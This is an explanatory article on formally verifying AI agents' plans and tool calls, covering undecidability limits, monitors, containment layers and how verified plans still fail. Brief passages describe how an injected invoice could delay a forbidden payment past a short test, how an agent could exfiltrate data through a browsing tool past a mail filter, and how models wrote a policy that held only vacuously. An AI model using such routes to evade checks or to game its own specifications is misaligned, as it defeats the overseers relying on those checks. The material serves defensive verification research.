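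The rules also need careful reading. Agentproof's rule language has no operators that refer to earlier events. Its sample "Deploy approval" policy, `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, requires approval after a deployment rather than before it. The policy's automaton reports a breach only when a second deployment comes before any approval, so a single deployment that nobody approves would pass. A separate, optional check is closer to rule A. It removes every human step from the graph and tests whether a sensitive tool is still reachable. If it is, some path to that tool avoids human approval.

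Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows that they wrote themselves, with 5 to 12 nodes each. Five (28%) had structural defects such as dead ends. When the researchers enforced a lenient rule requiring a human step anywhere in the graph, ten (56%) broke it, although some of these were arguably too low-risk to need one. The researchers deliberately included common mistakes in the workflows, so these figures don't measure how often real agents have such defects.

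Xavier and colleagues compared the product search with traces of the same workflows, generating ten random traces per workflow and checking them against 15 policies. For the two main kinds of rule, the product search found every violation that appeared in the traces. It also found one that appeared in none of them, a path on which no human reviewed a drafted email.

The checks are fast enough at this scale. The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes, and the product search needed at most 24 pairs on the 18 workflows. Reading the graph correctly may be harder than checking it quickly. In LangGraph, Agentproof recognizes a human step by the word "human" in its name, so it could mistake a step called `manager_review` for a call to a language model.

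### Plans whose steps are language models

A bank's payment service does much the same thing every time, so the firm can write a contract for it. Many agents' plans contain steps like "find the cause of this bug", which have no such contract because a language model carries them out. In *Lean4Agent*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used Lean to try to verify these plans as well. Their system has three layers, two of which work before the run.

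The first layer checks structure. It would reject a plan in which a step reads a variable that no earlier step has produced. In one example, four searches run in parallel and a later step merges their results, but nothing passes the results out of the parallel branches, so the merging step has nothing to read.

The second layer checks meaning. A language model reads the instruction for each step and writes down what the step needs and what it should achieve, much like a tool contract. Lean then checks that earlier steps establish everything each step needs. One plan for repairing software failed because its steps ran without access to the earlier conversation, so the step meant to verify the fix couldn't see the evidence it needed from the step that made the fix.

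This layer assumes that if a step's requirements hold, the model carrying out the step can achieve its intended result. Wang, Huang and colleagues call this assumption LLMExec. It requires only that a good outcome be possible, whereas a contract for `pay` describes every successful call. The steps of a plan that passes therefore fit together, but any of them may still go wrong in a particular run.

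The third layer checks whether each step in the finished trace did what it should have, and identifies the step that failed. Programs can check 1,302 of the 1,460 conditions in the plans the researchers studied. A language model has to judge the remaining 158, such as whether there is enough evidence that a fix is complete. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) uses conditions of this kind as rewards for training agents.

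To test whether the second layer is useful, Wang, Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 40 plans. For each of two kinds of task, they picked three plans that passed and three that failed, and ran them with five language models.

| Task | Plans that passed | Plans that failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hard software repairs | 58.3% solved | 43.5% solved | 14.8 points |
| 100 questions about AI papers | 36.6% correct | 27.5% correct | 9.1 points |

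Each group had three plans, so other features of the plans could explain some of the difference. The repairs are more convincing evidence. When the researchers gave the steps of the software plan access to the earlier conversation, the plan passed the check, and the success rate rose from 52% to 62% for GPT-5.2 and from 48% to 60% for GLM-5.

The language model wrote mostly accurate contracts. A manual review found 36 errors among the 1,460 conditions, and correcting them changed none of the verdicts. But plans that passed the check still failed on about 42% of the software repairs. In those runs, either some step did not achieve what its contract required, or the contracts required too little.

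Those results measure how often agents complete tasks, not how often they break a policy. Lean4Agent is good evidence that checking a plan can catch badly designed work, but it doesn't give the kind of guarantee the firm wants for rule A.

### What a passed check proves

For the corrected invoice plan, the guarantee has this form:

the contracts are true ∧ the run follows the plan ⇒ the run obeys rule A

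The proof covers every run, including runs with invoices nobody anticipated. While its two conditions hold, there is no breach rate to estimate, and it still applies if the mix of invoices changes.

The guarantee also covers only the rules the firm wrote down, so a plan that pays an approved invoice twice would still pass.

The method also needs a plan. Dantas and colleagues found that graphs are the easiest plans to analyze before deployment, but that neither graphs nor traces allow both open-ended planning and complete verification in advance.

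### Asking another language model instead

Asking a second language model whether the plan obeys the rules would be much less work, because nobody would have to write contracts or formulas. Measured results for this approach vary widely.

*VerAct*, a paper by Nguyen from a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, tested language models that verified their own proposed actions against limits such as maximum doses of medication. Performance fell by 41%. Nguyen attributes 62.9% of the problems to confusion about time and 33.5% to mistakes in arithmetic. In the method the paper proposes, a model still suggests each action, but a symbolic checker, which applies fixed logical rules, decides whether it is safe. Across 28,080 episodes with four models, this method succeeded 80.1% of the time and broke no constraints. The checker enforces the constraints, so the lack of violations is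 expected and the success rate is more informative.

Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, got nearly the opposite result. They gave GPT-5 written plans and a description of the starting situation, the permitted actions and the goal. When GPT-5 judged directly whether each plan was valid, it was right 99.6% of the time. When it instead translated the plan and goal into formal logic and an automated checker checked whether the plan was valid, accuracy fell to 95.9%, excluding the 6.9% of cases in which the checker couldn't read the translation. If those cases count as failures, accuracy was about 89%.

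The weakness was in translating the plans, not in the checker. GPT-5 had to build a new formal model for every plan, and some of its models passed the check without fully matching the original. Most of the wrong verdicts rejected valid plans, which is safer than accepting invalid ones. In the invoice example, people write the contracts and rule A once, and the plan is already in a form the checker can read, so there is much less to translate.

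The tasks were also different. Ramani and colleagues used plans that were simple lists of actions, with every relevant fact stated. Wang, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to score the plans they had tested with Lean, some of which had flaws that were much harder to spot. For questions about AI papers, its scores mostly agreed with Lean's verdicts. For software repair, the three plans that had passed scored 2, 0 and 8, and the three that had failed scored 4, 5 and 8. On average, GPT-5.5 gave higher scores to the plans that worked less well, often because it overlooked what information each step had access to. Six plans are too few to estimate an error rate, but a strong model can evidently miss a serious flaw in a plan.

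A judge that is right 99.6% of the time still doesn't prove that a plan follows the rules. If that accuracy carried over to invoice plans, about 40 in 10,000 verdicts would be wrong, and the firm would not know which ones. An attacker could also write a plan or a tool description to mislead the judge. If a solver finds no counterexample to rule A, however, it has proved that the plan follows that rule, assuming the contracts hold.

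But a solver needs a formula, and some requirements don't have one. The firm may want its receipts to be polite, or its assistant to query an invoice that looks suspicious. Meijer makes the same point about asking for a "safe" answer, since a proof system can't supply a definition of safety that nobody has written. The firm would have to rely on a person or a language model to judge such requirements, and either may be wrong.

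## What does undecidability rule out, and how do verifiers work within it?

Even when a rule is an exact formula, a checker can't always work out whether a plan obeys it. The invoice plan was easy to check because it has only four paths. But a generated program can loop, call itself and run for any length of time, and no procedure gives the right verdict on every such program. A question is decidable if some procedure always answers it correctly in finite time, and questions like this one are undecidable.

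### The halting problem and the forbidden payment

The best-known undecidable question is the halting problem: given a program and its input, will the program ever stop? Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure always answers it correctly. Suppose that someone had written one, `halts(p, x)`, which returns true if program p stops on input x and false if it runs forever. It would then be easy to write this program:

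```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p): loop forever
    otherwise: stop
```

Suppose we run `contrary` on its own text. If `halts` returns true, meaning that `contrary` stops, then `contrary` loops forever. If `halts` returns false, `contrary` stops. Either answer is wrong, so `halts` can't exist.

If a program stops, anyone can confirm this by running it until it does. Confirming that a program never stops is harder. Running it isn't enough, because a program that has run for a year may stop tomorrow, and no other method works for every program.

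The same difficulty affects agents' plans. Take any computation M that makes no tool calls, and any input x for it. Suppose that nobody has approved invoice 1042, for 900 euros, and that the assistant submits this plan:

```
1  run M on x
2  pay(1042, 900)
```

The plan makes the forbidden payment only if it gets past line 1:

the plan obeys rule A ⇔ M never stops on x

A checker that gave the right verdict on every plan of this form would solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists. Pérez-Acle takes this construction from Alfonseca and colleagues, who used it to argue that nobody can guarantee that a superintelligent machine will stay contained.

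A cleverer checker doesn't help, because the proof covers every procedure. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) points out that this includes a language model acting as the checker. Randomness doesn't help either. Pérez-Acle shows that if a randomized checker were right at least two-thirds of the time on every plan, it could be converted into one that was always right.

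The computation in line 1 can be quite ordinary. Goldbach's conjecture, which was still open in November 2026, holds that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. A short plan can turn it into a question about payments:

```
for n = 4, 6, 8, ...:
    if n is not the sum of two primes: pay(1042, 900)
```

This plan obeys rule A exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Test runs don't help, because the conjecture has no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. Pérez-Acle ran a version of the plan for up to a million steps, and it passed every test. A similar plan, built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, failed at step 1,001. To approve the Goldbach plan, a checker would need a proof of the conjecture.

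### Rice's theorem

Rule A is only one example. By Rice's theorem (1953), no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if that property depends only on what the program does and some programs have it while others don't.

Rice's original theorem concerns the results that programs return, which isn't quite enough for agents, because a program can make a payment and then never return anything. Amer and colleagues therefore prove a version for the sequence of actions a program performs. Their proof resembles the payment plan. It starts with a property that a program which does nothing lacks, and a program q that has it. They then build a new program that runs M on x without performing any actions and afterwards behaves like q. The new program has the property if M stops; otherwise it does nothing and lacks the property. Deciding whether it has the property would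 therefore again solve the halting problem. If a program that does nothing has the property, the same argument works for the property's opposite.

The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether the word `pay` appears in a plan, which a checker can easily decide. The theorem also doesn't cover "makes no payment in its first 1,000 steps", because two programs that perform the same actions at different speeds can differ on this property. A checker can decide it by running the plan for 1,000 steps.

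### Which verdicts a checker can confirm

The firm's three rules are all undecidable, but not all in the same way. Pérez-Acle calls a category of plans confirmable if some procedure eventually accepts every plan in the category and never accepts any other plan. The procedure may run forever on those other plans.

| Kind of rule | Violations confirmable? | Compliance confirmable? |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition, like rule A | yes | no |
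| Confidentiality, like rule C | no | no |
| Eventual response, like rule B | no | no |

Running the plan will eventually expose any violation of a prohibition, but compliance can't be confirmed, because for the payment plan that would mean confirming that M never stops.

Confidentiality is harder because, in general, nobody can confirm either compliance or a leak. Suppose a plan runs M and then copies the amount of Alder's invoice into a mail to Birch. It keeps the secret only if M never stops, so nobody can confirm compliance in general. Another plan mails "Paid" to Birch immediately if Alder's invoice is small, but runs M first if the invoice is large. If M stops, Birch gets the same mail in both cases, and Pérez-Acle's definition ignores the difference in timing. If M never stops, Birch gets mail only when the invoice is small, which reveals something about Alder. Confirming this leak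 would require confirming that M never stops, which nobody can do in general.

For eventual response, too, neither compliance nor violation can always be confirmed. Suppose the firm numbers its invoices without limit, and for invoice n the assistant runs M for n steps and sends a receipt unless M has stopped by then. If M never stops, every invoice gets a receipt. If M stops at step 5,000, no invoice from number 5,000 onwards gets one. Confirming compliance would again mean confirming that M never stops. If the assistant instead runs M to the end before sending any receipt, confirming a violation would mean confirming that M never stops.

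A general theorem of Pérez-Acle's underlies all these cases. Roughly, a category is confirmable exactly when a finite record of visible behaviour is enough to show that a plan belongs to it. It therefore helps, where possible, to require the plan to do something visible, as in "When handling invoice 1042, the assistant asks the manager before making any payment." Once the assistant has asked, nothing it does later can undo that. But confirming the same requirement for every possible invoice would take infinitely many records.

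### A safe plan that the checker must leave out

Since compliance with a prohibition isn't confirmable, every sound checker fails to approve some safe plans. Pérez-Acle constructs one from the checker's own code:

```
search for evidence that would make the checker approve this plan
if the search succeeds: pay(1042, 900)
```

If such evidence existed, the plan would find it and make the forbidden payment, and the checker would have approved a plan that breaks the rule. A sound checker never does that, so the search goes on forever and the plan never pays. The plan is therefore safe, but the checker can't approve it. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own text in this way.

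The plan consists of the checker's code plus a wrapper of fixed size. A sound checker of n bits therefore fails to approve a safe plan of about n bits. Pérez-Acle built such plans for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and the wrapper added 938 to 949 characters. None of the plans made the forbidden move in 100,000 steps.

The firm could add the missing plan to an approved list by hand, but the checker and the list together would be a new checker with its own missing plan, so there are always infinitely many missing plans.

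The plan the checker misses does nothing that anyone can see, and a checker can easily approve an empty plan, which behaves the same way. The firm therefore loses one way of writing a plan but no useful behaviour.

### What a time limit buys

If the firm stops every plan after T steps, the question becomes decidable. The checker can run the plan for T steps in a test environment and see whether it makes the payment. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can do much better. The proof uses a plan that runs the checker on the plan's own text and then does the opposite:

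```
verdict = checker(this plan, limit T)
if verdict == "safe": pay(1042, 900)
otherwise: stop
```

Checking a plan by reading its code can't always be faster than running it. If the checker gives its verdict on this plan early enough for the plan to act on it, the verdict is wrong. To be right, the checker must use roughly the whole time limit T, even though the plan's text grows only with the number of digits in T.

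Pérez-Acle tried this on eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each plan for the full limit was right every time. The other seven misjudged the plans written against them at every limit. Those seven checkers included one that ran the plan for half the limit, one that searched the code for the forbidden operation, and one that flipped a coin.

Real computers have finite memory, so every question about them is decidable in principle, but checking every possible state often takes too long. A program with only 64 bits of memory can be in 2⁶⁴ different states. At a billion states per second, going through them all would take about 585 years.

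Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach a similar conclusion about agents. With limits on the agent's context, the size of tool results and running time, its safety is decidable, provided that the checker can also decide which requests are dangerous. But the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time. If the checker can only ask what the agent would do next in a given context, the worst case is easy to calculate. For an agent that remembers its last L results, each a whole number from 0 to B, the checker may need

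(B + 1)ᴸ + L − 1

questions. With ten results between 0 and 99, that is about 10²⁰.

Inputs add a further cost, because Pérez-Acle's T steps are the price of checking one run on one fixed input.

### Random plans and hostile plans

All these results concern the worst case. To find out how often ordinary programs cause trouble, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions and tested them for various numbers of steps. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and short tests caught most of those. Among the 24-instruction programs, 8-step tests missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, 16-step tests missed 2.9%, and 32-step tests missed 0.2%. Across all program lengths, 64-step tests missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

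In the confidentiality tests, up to 0.37% of compliant programs failed however long the test ran. These programs published the same endless sequence in both runs, but at different speeds, so whenever the test stopped, one output was longer than the other.

Random strings of instructions are a poor model of plans that a language model writes for a purpose, so we can infer little about agents from the 1.6%. The contrast with the hostile programs is more useful, because the same kind of short test that caught every unsafe random program failed every time against a program written to defeat it. A bookkeeping firm might accept a short test if bad plans arose only by accident. But an attacker who can plant instructions in an invoice can influence the plan, and may be able to delay the bad payment until after the test.

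### Does the theorem make verification hopeless?

Several papers from 2026 draw strong conclusions from Rice's theorem. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) argues that any attempt to judge from an arbitrary program's behaviour whether it complies with a policy must fail, and that better algorithms can only produce better approximations. *Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) says that the gap between what such systems promise and what they can prove follows mathematically from the approach. Franco and Gershenson conclude that guardrails, certificates and lists of approved tools can never be perfect.

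The theorem itself is not in doubt. The disagreement is about what follows from it, and much of it comes down to the order of two quantifiers. The theorem rules out this:

∃ checker ∀ plan : the checker decides correctly whether the plan is safe

Undecidability still allows a proof that one particular plan is safe, or a checker that approves thousands of plans and refuses the rest. Amer and colleagues explain that formally verifying one operating-system kernel doesn't conflict with undecidability, because the proof isn't a procedure for judging every program. Franco and Gershenson also accept that someone could, in principle, prove a single agent safe. Their theorem is that every fixed method of certification fails to certify some safe agents.

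For an operator who can refuse plans, this is a much smaller problem. The firm never promised to run every safe plan. If the checker can't prove that a plan obeys rule A, it can reject the plan and let the language model write a simpler one. Pérez-Acle gives the condition under which this works. Let O be the plans the firm is obliged to accept and P all the plans that obey the rule. The firm needs a set A of accepted plans such that

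O ⊆ A ⊆ P

and a procedure that decides which plans belong to A. It doesn't matter that no procedure decides P.

Amer and colleagues warn that blocking more isn't always safer, because a blocked output may have contained a warning or a remedy. At the bookkeeping firm, refusing a correct plan might mean paying an urgent invoice late. Amer and colleagues also note that the theorem gives no minimum for the average error rate, so it can't show that a particular checker performs badly in ordinary use.

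The dispute is also narrower than the titles suggest, because McCann accepts in *The Two Boundaries* that a sufficiently restricted language can make compliance decidable, though it limits what programs can express. The alternative in both of McCann's papers is to let programs compute freely but make them request each effect as data, which a separate component checks. Whether a program will ever make an unapproved payment is undecidable, but checking whether a requested payment has an approval takes one lookup.

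### Different powers for different mechanisms

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider showed that static analysis, which judges a program without running it, can enforce exactly the decidable policies. They also showed that monitors that watch a run and can stop it can enforce only policies whose violations can be confirmed, which covers rule A but not rules B and C. Ray later did similar work for gates on agents' tool calls.

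Hamlen and his co-authors also studied a third mechanism, which rewrites the program before it runs. For rule A, a rewriter could insert this line before every payment:

```
if amount > 500 and not approved: stop
```

A checker can easily confirm that the line is there. If the original plan obeys rule A, the inserted line never stops it, so the new plan behaves like the old one. Every plan that obeys rule A therefore has an equivalent that a simple checker can approve, including the plans that no checker could approve as written. So when a rule prohibits visible actions, undecidability doesn't force the firm to give up any useful behaviour.

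The drawback is that a faulty plan now stops in the middle of a run, possibly after causing other side effects. The trick also doesn't work for rules B and C, because no single call breaks them.

### A short plan without loops

Pérez-Acle suggests some questions for deciding whether the impossibility results apply to a real system. Can the agent submit any program, with no fixed limit on running time? Does the rule concern what the plan visibly does? Must every verdict come with supporting evidence that a machine can check?

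For the six-line invoice plan, the first answer is no and the last two are yes. The plan has no loops and makes at most four tool calls per run, so every run ends as long as every call returns. A solver can cover all the possible amounts, even though they are unlimited.

Whether an agent's behavior can be predicted depends on its tools as much as its plan. Franco and Gershenson's proof uses a "relay" agent that calls one tool and, if the tool returns, makes a dangerous request. The agent's own logic is trivial, but predicting what it does is undecidable because the tool may run forever. If every tool were certain to return, the relay's behavior would be predictable because it would always make the request. The firm could ensure that tools return by setting a time limit on each call.

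A list of approved tools doesn't help if one of them can run arbitrary code. Franco and Gershenson show that an agent restricted to approved tools can still pass a dangerous program to an interpreter as data. If the firm gave its assistant a `run_script` tool, a checker could confirm that the plan calls only approved tools without determining anything about what the script does.

Conditions in the plan can also cause trouble. Amer and colleagues note that statements about whole numbers are decidable if they involve only addition, but undecidable if they can also involve multiplication. A plan without loops could therefore still contain a condition that a solver can't decide, if it multiplied unknown whole numbers of unlimited size. The invoice plan only compares an amount with 500, so it has no need for such multiplication.

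### Restricting the plan language

One way to stay within the limit is to use a planning language that can't express the difficult programs. *PlanCompiler* (Harikumar, 2026) is a strict example. Its language model can only choose steps from a fixed list and fill in their settings. Ordinary code then applies seven checks, which confirm, among other things, that every step exists, that each step's output has the type the next step expects, and that the plan contains no cycles. If the plan passes, the system assembles a program from prewritten pieces and runs it without calling the model again.

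On 300 data-processing tasks, PlanCompiler was more reliable than asking a model to write the program freely. In one set of 50 tasks with misleading descriptions of the data, it succeeded on 44, GPT-4.1 on 20 and Claude Sonnet on 26. The whole suite cost about $0.36 to run with PlanCompiler, compared with $2.14 for GPT-4.1 and $18.39 for Claude. The models are old and the tasks suited PlanCompiler's format, so the gap may be smaller with newer models or other tasks. The tests measured task success and did not check whether plans obeyed a policy.

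The restrictions are severe. In the version Harikumar tested, a plan can't branch, combine the results of two steps, or use any kind of step more than once. Even the corrected invoice plan couldn't be written, because it branches once on the amount. The restrictions also left a loophole, because one permitted step ran SQL queries, and the model sometimes used it for calculations that belonged in a more tightly controlled step. When that happened, the output lacked a required column.

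Less severe restrictions are possible. Agentproof's finite graphs may contain both branches and loops, and its search still always ends.

However, a finite model alone doesn't make a checker accurate. Pérez-Acle tested a crude rule, which accepts a model only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it, on every possible model with three, four and five states. The rule never accepted an unsafe model, but it accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states and only 47.3% of those with five. A larger model has more places where the forbidden action can appear without any run reaching it, and the rule rejects all such models. For confidentiality, the corresponding rule's acceptance rate fell from 35.3% to 10.9%.

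A search of the graph classifies every one of these models correctly, so undecidability does not cause these losses. The figures measure how much the firm would lose by banning the word `pay` instead of checking which payments a run can reach.

### Time limits, refusals and proofs

Other systems allow a more general language but limit how long programs can run. The Ethereum blockchain charges each transaction for its computation and stops it when its budget of "gas" runs out. A verifier then has to consider only a limited run instead of everything the program might ever do. That check may still take as long as the run itself, and the limit also stops legitimate programs that need more time.

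Linux's eBPF system lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a faulty program could do a lot of damage. Before a program is loaded, a verifier tries to prove it safe and rejects it if it can't. Pérez-Acle gives this as an example of a checker that accepts a decidable set of safe programs and leaves out others. The verifier may reject a safe program, which the programmer then has to rewrite.

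With proof-carrying code, whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it is safe, and the recipient only has to check the proof. Meijer's proposal that a model should write a Lean proof along with its plan is a version of this. The program can contain loops, but the recipient still refuses a safe program that comes without a proof, and some safe programs have no proof that the checker would accept.

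### Verifying the framework instead of the plan

An operator can also verify the software that carries out the model's tool calls, instead of verifying the model's plan. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) call this software the containment layer and prove that it never carries out a request that breaks the policy. Their proof makes no assumptions about the model, which may request any action the interface allows, in any order.

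For rule A, the framework would keep a list of approved invoices and refuse any payment above 500 euros for an invoice not on the list. The proof needs a condition I, for instance that the list contains only invoices the manager has approved. I must hold at the start, and every step must preserve it:

∀ state s, ∀ call a : I(s) ⇒ the resulting effect obeys rule A ∧ I(next state)

By induction, rule A then holds after any number of steps. Nobody has to predict which calls the model will make, so the halting problem doesn't arise. Suppose the assistant submits the plan that runs M and then pays. The framework blocks the payment if M stops, so the firm never needs to work out whether M will stop.

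Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents. The policy allowed the agent to read files only inside its workspace, call only approved tools, and take a limited number of steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specification and the proof for two example workflows. Each of the four runs used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Dafny then checked each path in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

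The guarantee depends on every side effect going through the verified software. In McCann's example of a failure, an operator filters an agent's outgoing mail, but the agent puts confidential data into a web address and sends it out through the browsing tool. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that a tool that can run any command would leave a similar gap in containment verification, because the proof would cover the request to run a command but not what the command does.

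The researchers also found a failure that got past all three of their quality checks and the final proof. When the models could see the framework's code while writing the policy, they left one field permanently empty in the workflow that the policy template didn't fit. The rule about that field was then true only because there was nothing for it to forbid. Hiding the code from the step that wrote the policy avoided this problem, but the researchers still recommend also checking that each rule applies to something.

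### The falling cost of proofs

Until recently, the main obstacle to proving programs correct was the amount of work, not undecidability. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives the example of CompCert, a verified C compiler whose proofs take eight times as many lines of code as the compiler itself. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to change this, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and an AI model can then try again.

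Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Proofs on this scale would previously have taken far too much expert time. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, notes that formal verification had until then been too expensive for almost everyone.

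The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. Claude turned existing tests of this kind into statements about all inputs up to a certain size, then proved them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs and inputs of less than 64 megabytes. They show that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so testing could not cover them all.

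A typical proof has about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report in Russian. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that earlier tests had missed.

This is strong evidence against the claim that Rice's theorem makes verification hopeless in practice. Developers wrote these libraries in general-purpose languages, with no thought of making them easy to verify. No procedure can decide such questions for every program, but Claude proved the answers for these libraries. The same result is weaker evidence about agents' plans, because a library stays in use for years, so a proof that takes a lot of work can be worthwhile, whereas an agent may run a plan once and discard it.

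It therefore makes sense to put the most effort into the framework, which stays the same while the plans change. Work on this has begun. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe in *The proof is in the spec* how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal version of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider this a good way to find bugs but not yet a proof that the code is correct.

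Proofs can also cover machine code, as well as source code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof, made with AI models and expert guidance, about a complete x86 program, including its standard library. Because the proof is about the machine code, it doesn't depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

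## How can a verified plan still go wrong?

The proof about the corrected invoice plan covers every run, but it takes the firm's rule and the tool contracts as given, and either can be wrong. Facts can also change after the check or stay unknown until the run produces them, and for some tasks nobody can write a complete plan in advance. In all these cases the checker can work correctly and the firm can still lose money. (An agent may also depart from its verified plan, a separate problem that He and colleagues measured in *Soteria*.)

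### The policy leaves something out

Meijer gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete two files, `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`. The agent has a tool that deletes every file whose name matches a pattern. Two calls would delete just those files, but the model writes a shorter plan with a single call that uses the pattern `*.txt`, which deletes every text file.

Suppose the policy states the required result in the obvious way:

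foo.txt ∉ files ∧ bar.txt ∉ files

The checker accepts the plan, because both files are gone after the call. The formula doesn't mention `thesis.txt`, which is gone too.

What is missing is a frame condition, a statement that nothing else changes. For this task it would be:

∀ f : f ≠ foo.txt ∧ f ≠ bar.txt ⇒ (f ∈ files after ⇔ f ∈ files before)

With this condition the checker rejects `*.txt`, because `thesis.txt` existed before the call and not afterwards. The tool's contract also needs a frame condition, which is the one Meijer writes out: files that don't match the pattern stay as they were. Without it, the checker would have to reject even the careful plan with two calls, because the contract wouldn't rule out that deleting `foo.txt` also removes `thesis.txt`. McCarthy and Hayes described this difficulty, known as the frame problem, in 1969.

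A frame condition protects only what it mentions. The one above covers only whether files exist, so an agent that could also edit files might empty `thesis.txt` without violating the condition. For the invoice assistant, a useful frame condition would be that handling an invoice causes at most one transfer and leaves all other invoices alone. That would rule out paying an approved invoice twice, which rule A allows.

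The trace of the deletion contains the argument `*.txt`, so a person who knew what the user had asked for would probably notice the fault. An automatic check of the trace against the original formula would miss it for the same reason the check of the plan did.

### The formula doesn't mean what the rule means

A policy that is complete in English can also be mistranslated into logic. Language models now do some of this translation, and if they make a mistake, the checker proves the wrong statement and reports no problem.

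Dantas and colleagues cite results from Planetarium, a benchmark in which models translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal planning language. GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. A syntax check would therefore have missed the errors in about 71% of its translations, which were valid PDDL with the wrong meaning. The best specially trained model got 34.2% right.

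GPT-4o is an old model, and its successor, GPT-5, did far better on a related task, the plan-checking test by Ramani and colleagues. GPT-5's readable translations led to the right verdict 96% of the time, compared with 52% for GPT-4o's. The checker couldn't read 35% of GPT-4o's translations. However, a translation can distort the plan and still lead to the right verdict, so these figures are weaker evidence than a count of accurate translations would be.

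Another approach is to restrict what the model can write. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) had a model read the user's request and choose from ten templates, such as "b only after a" or "a requires b eventually". Ordinary code then turned the choice into a formula and rejected any reference to a tool that didn't exist, which completely removes that kind of error. When GPT-4.1 nano wrote formulas freely, only 182 of 655 were usable, mostly because the rest referred to things that didn't exist. But 493 of the 494 formulas Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote without templates were usable, so this kind of error hardly matters any more for better models.

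Errors of meaning are harder to remove. Nikolaou and colleagues tested the templates on the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging work. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified exactly the right set of required side effects for 85 of them. Even a formula that names the right tools can be too weak. One request was to look through recent transactions and change the password if anything seemed suspicious. CaMeLoT produced this formula, in which AG means "at every point on every path" and EF means "on some path, eventually":

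AG(get_most_recent_transactions ⇒ EF(update_password))

The requirement is only that a password change remain possible after the agent has read the transactions. A plan that changed the password only when nothing looked suspicious would also meet it. Even with a stricter requirement, CaMeLoT couldn't tell this plan from one that changed the password only when something did look suspicious, because its model of a plan leaves out the conditions on branches.

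Old traces can help find such errors if somebody already knows the right verdict. The firm could run its formula for rule A on Tuesday's trace, in which the assistant paid invoice 1042 without approval. If the formula accepts that trace, the formula is wrong. Nikolaou and colleagues ran a similar test on 20 pairs of plans, each with one good and one bad plan, and the extracted formulas gave the right verdict on all 40. They wrote these cases to fit the templates, so real requests are likely to be harder.

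### The tool contract is false

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Baya, an agent that writes a complete program before it visits a website. Baya needs a description of every operation the site offers, but site documentation is often wrong. One online shop's documentation marks the quantity as optional when a customer adds an item to a wishlist, but the site returns an error if it is missing. Baya tests its programs before running them, but only against simulated responses, so the tests can't reveal a requirement that the documentation omits.

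This false contract does little harm. The site refuses the request, the trace records the error, and Baya corrects the program and tries again, up to three times.

A tool that fails silently is more dangerous. Suppose the contract for `read_invoice` promises an amount in euros, but the tool returns pounds for British suppliers. An invoice for 480 pounds, or roughly 550 euros, then appears to be below the limit. The corrected plan pays it without asking the manager, although the proof contains no mistake. Checking the trace doesn't reveal the error either, because the amount is recorded as 480 throughout and the automaton for rule A accepts the trace. The firm would have to compare the trace with its bank statement to find the fault.

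*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in a system where one agent delegates tasks about industrial equipment to others. Sometimes a subordinate agent couldn't get data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a nearby machine or period instead. The program that had requested the data was already fixed, so it continued with the wrong figures. Comparing the request with the answer in the trace reveals the substitution, provided the answer states which machine and dates it covers. The program could make the same comparison and stop if they don't match, but only if its author thought to include that check.

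### The world changes after the check

Suppose the manager approves invoice 1041 at 10:00, notices at 10:05 that it is a duplicate, and withdraws the approval. The assistant pays it at 10:10. The proof doesn't rule this out, because the variable `approved` becomes true when the manager approves the invoice and nothing in the plan makes it false again. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

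The trace may also pass its check, because Rule A requires only an earlier approval, and there was one. Checking the trace would reveal the problem only if the trace recorded the withdrawal and the rule excluded withdrawn approvals.

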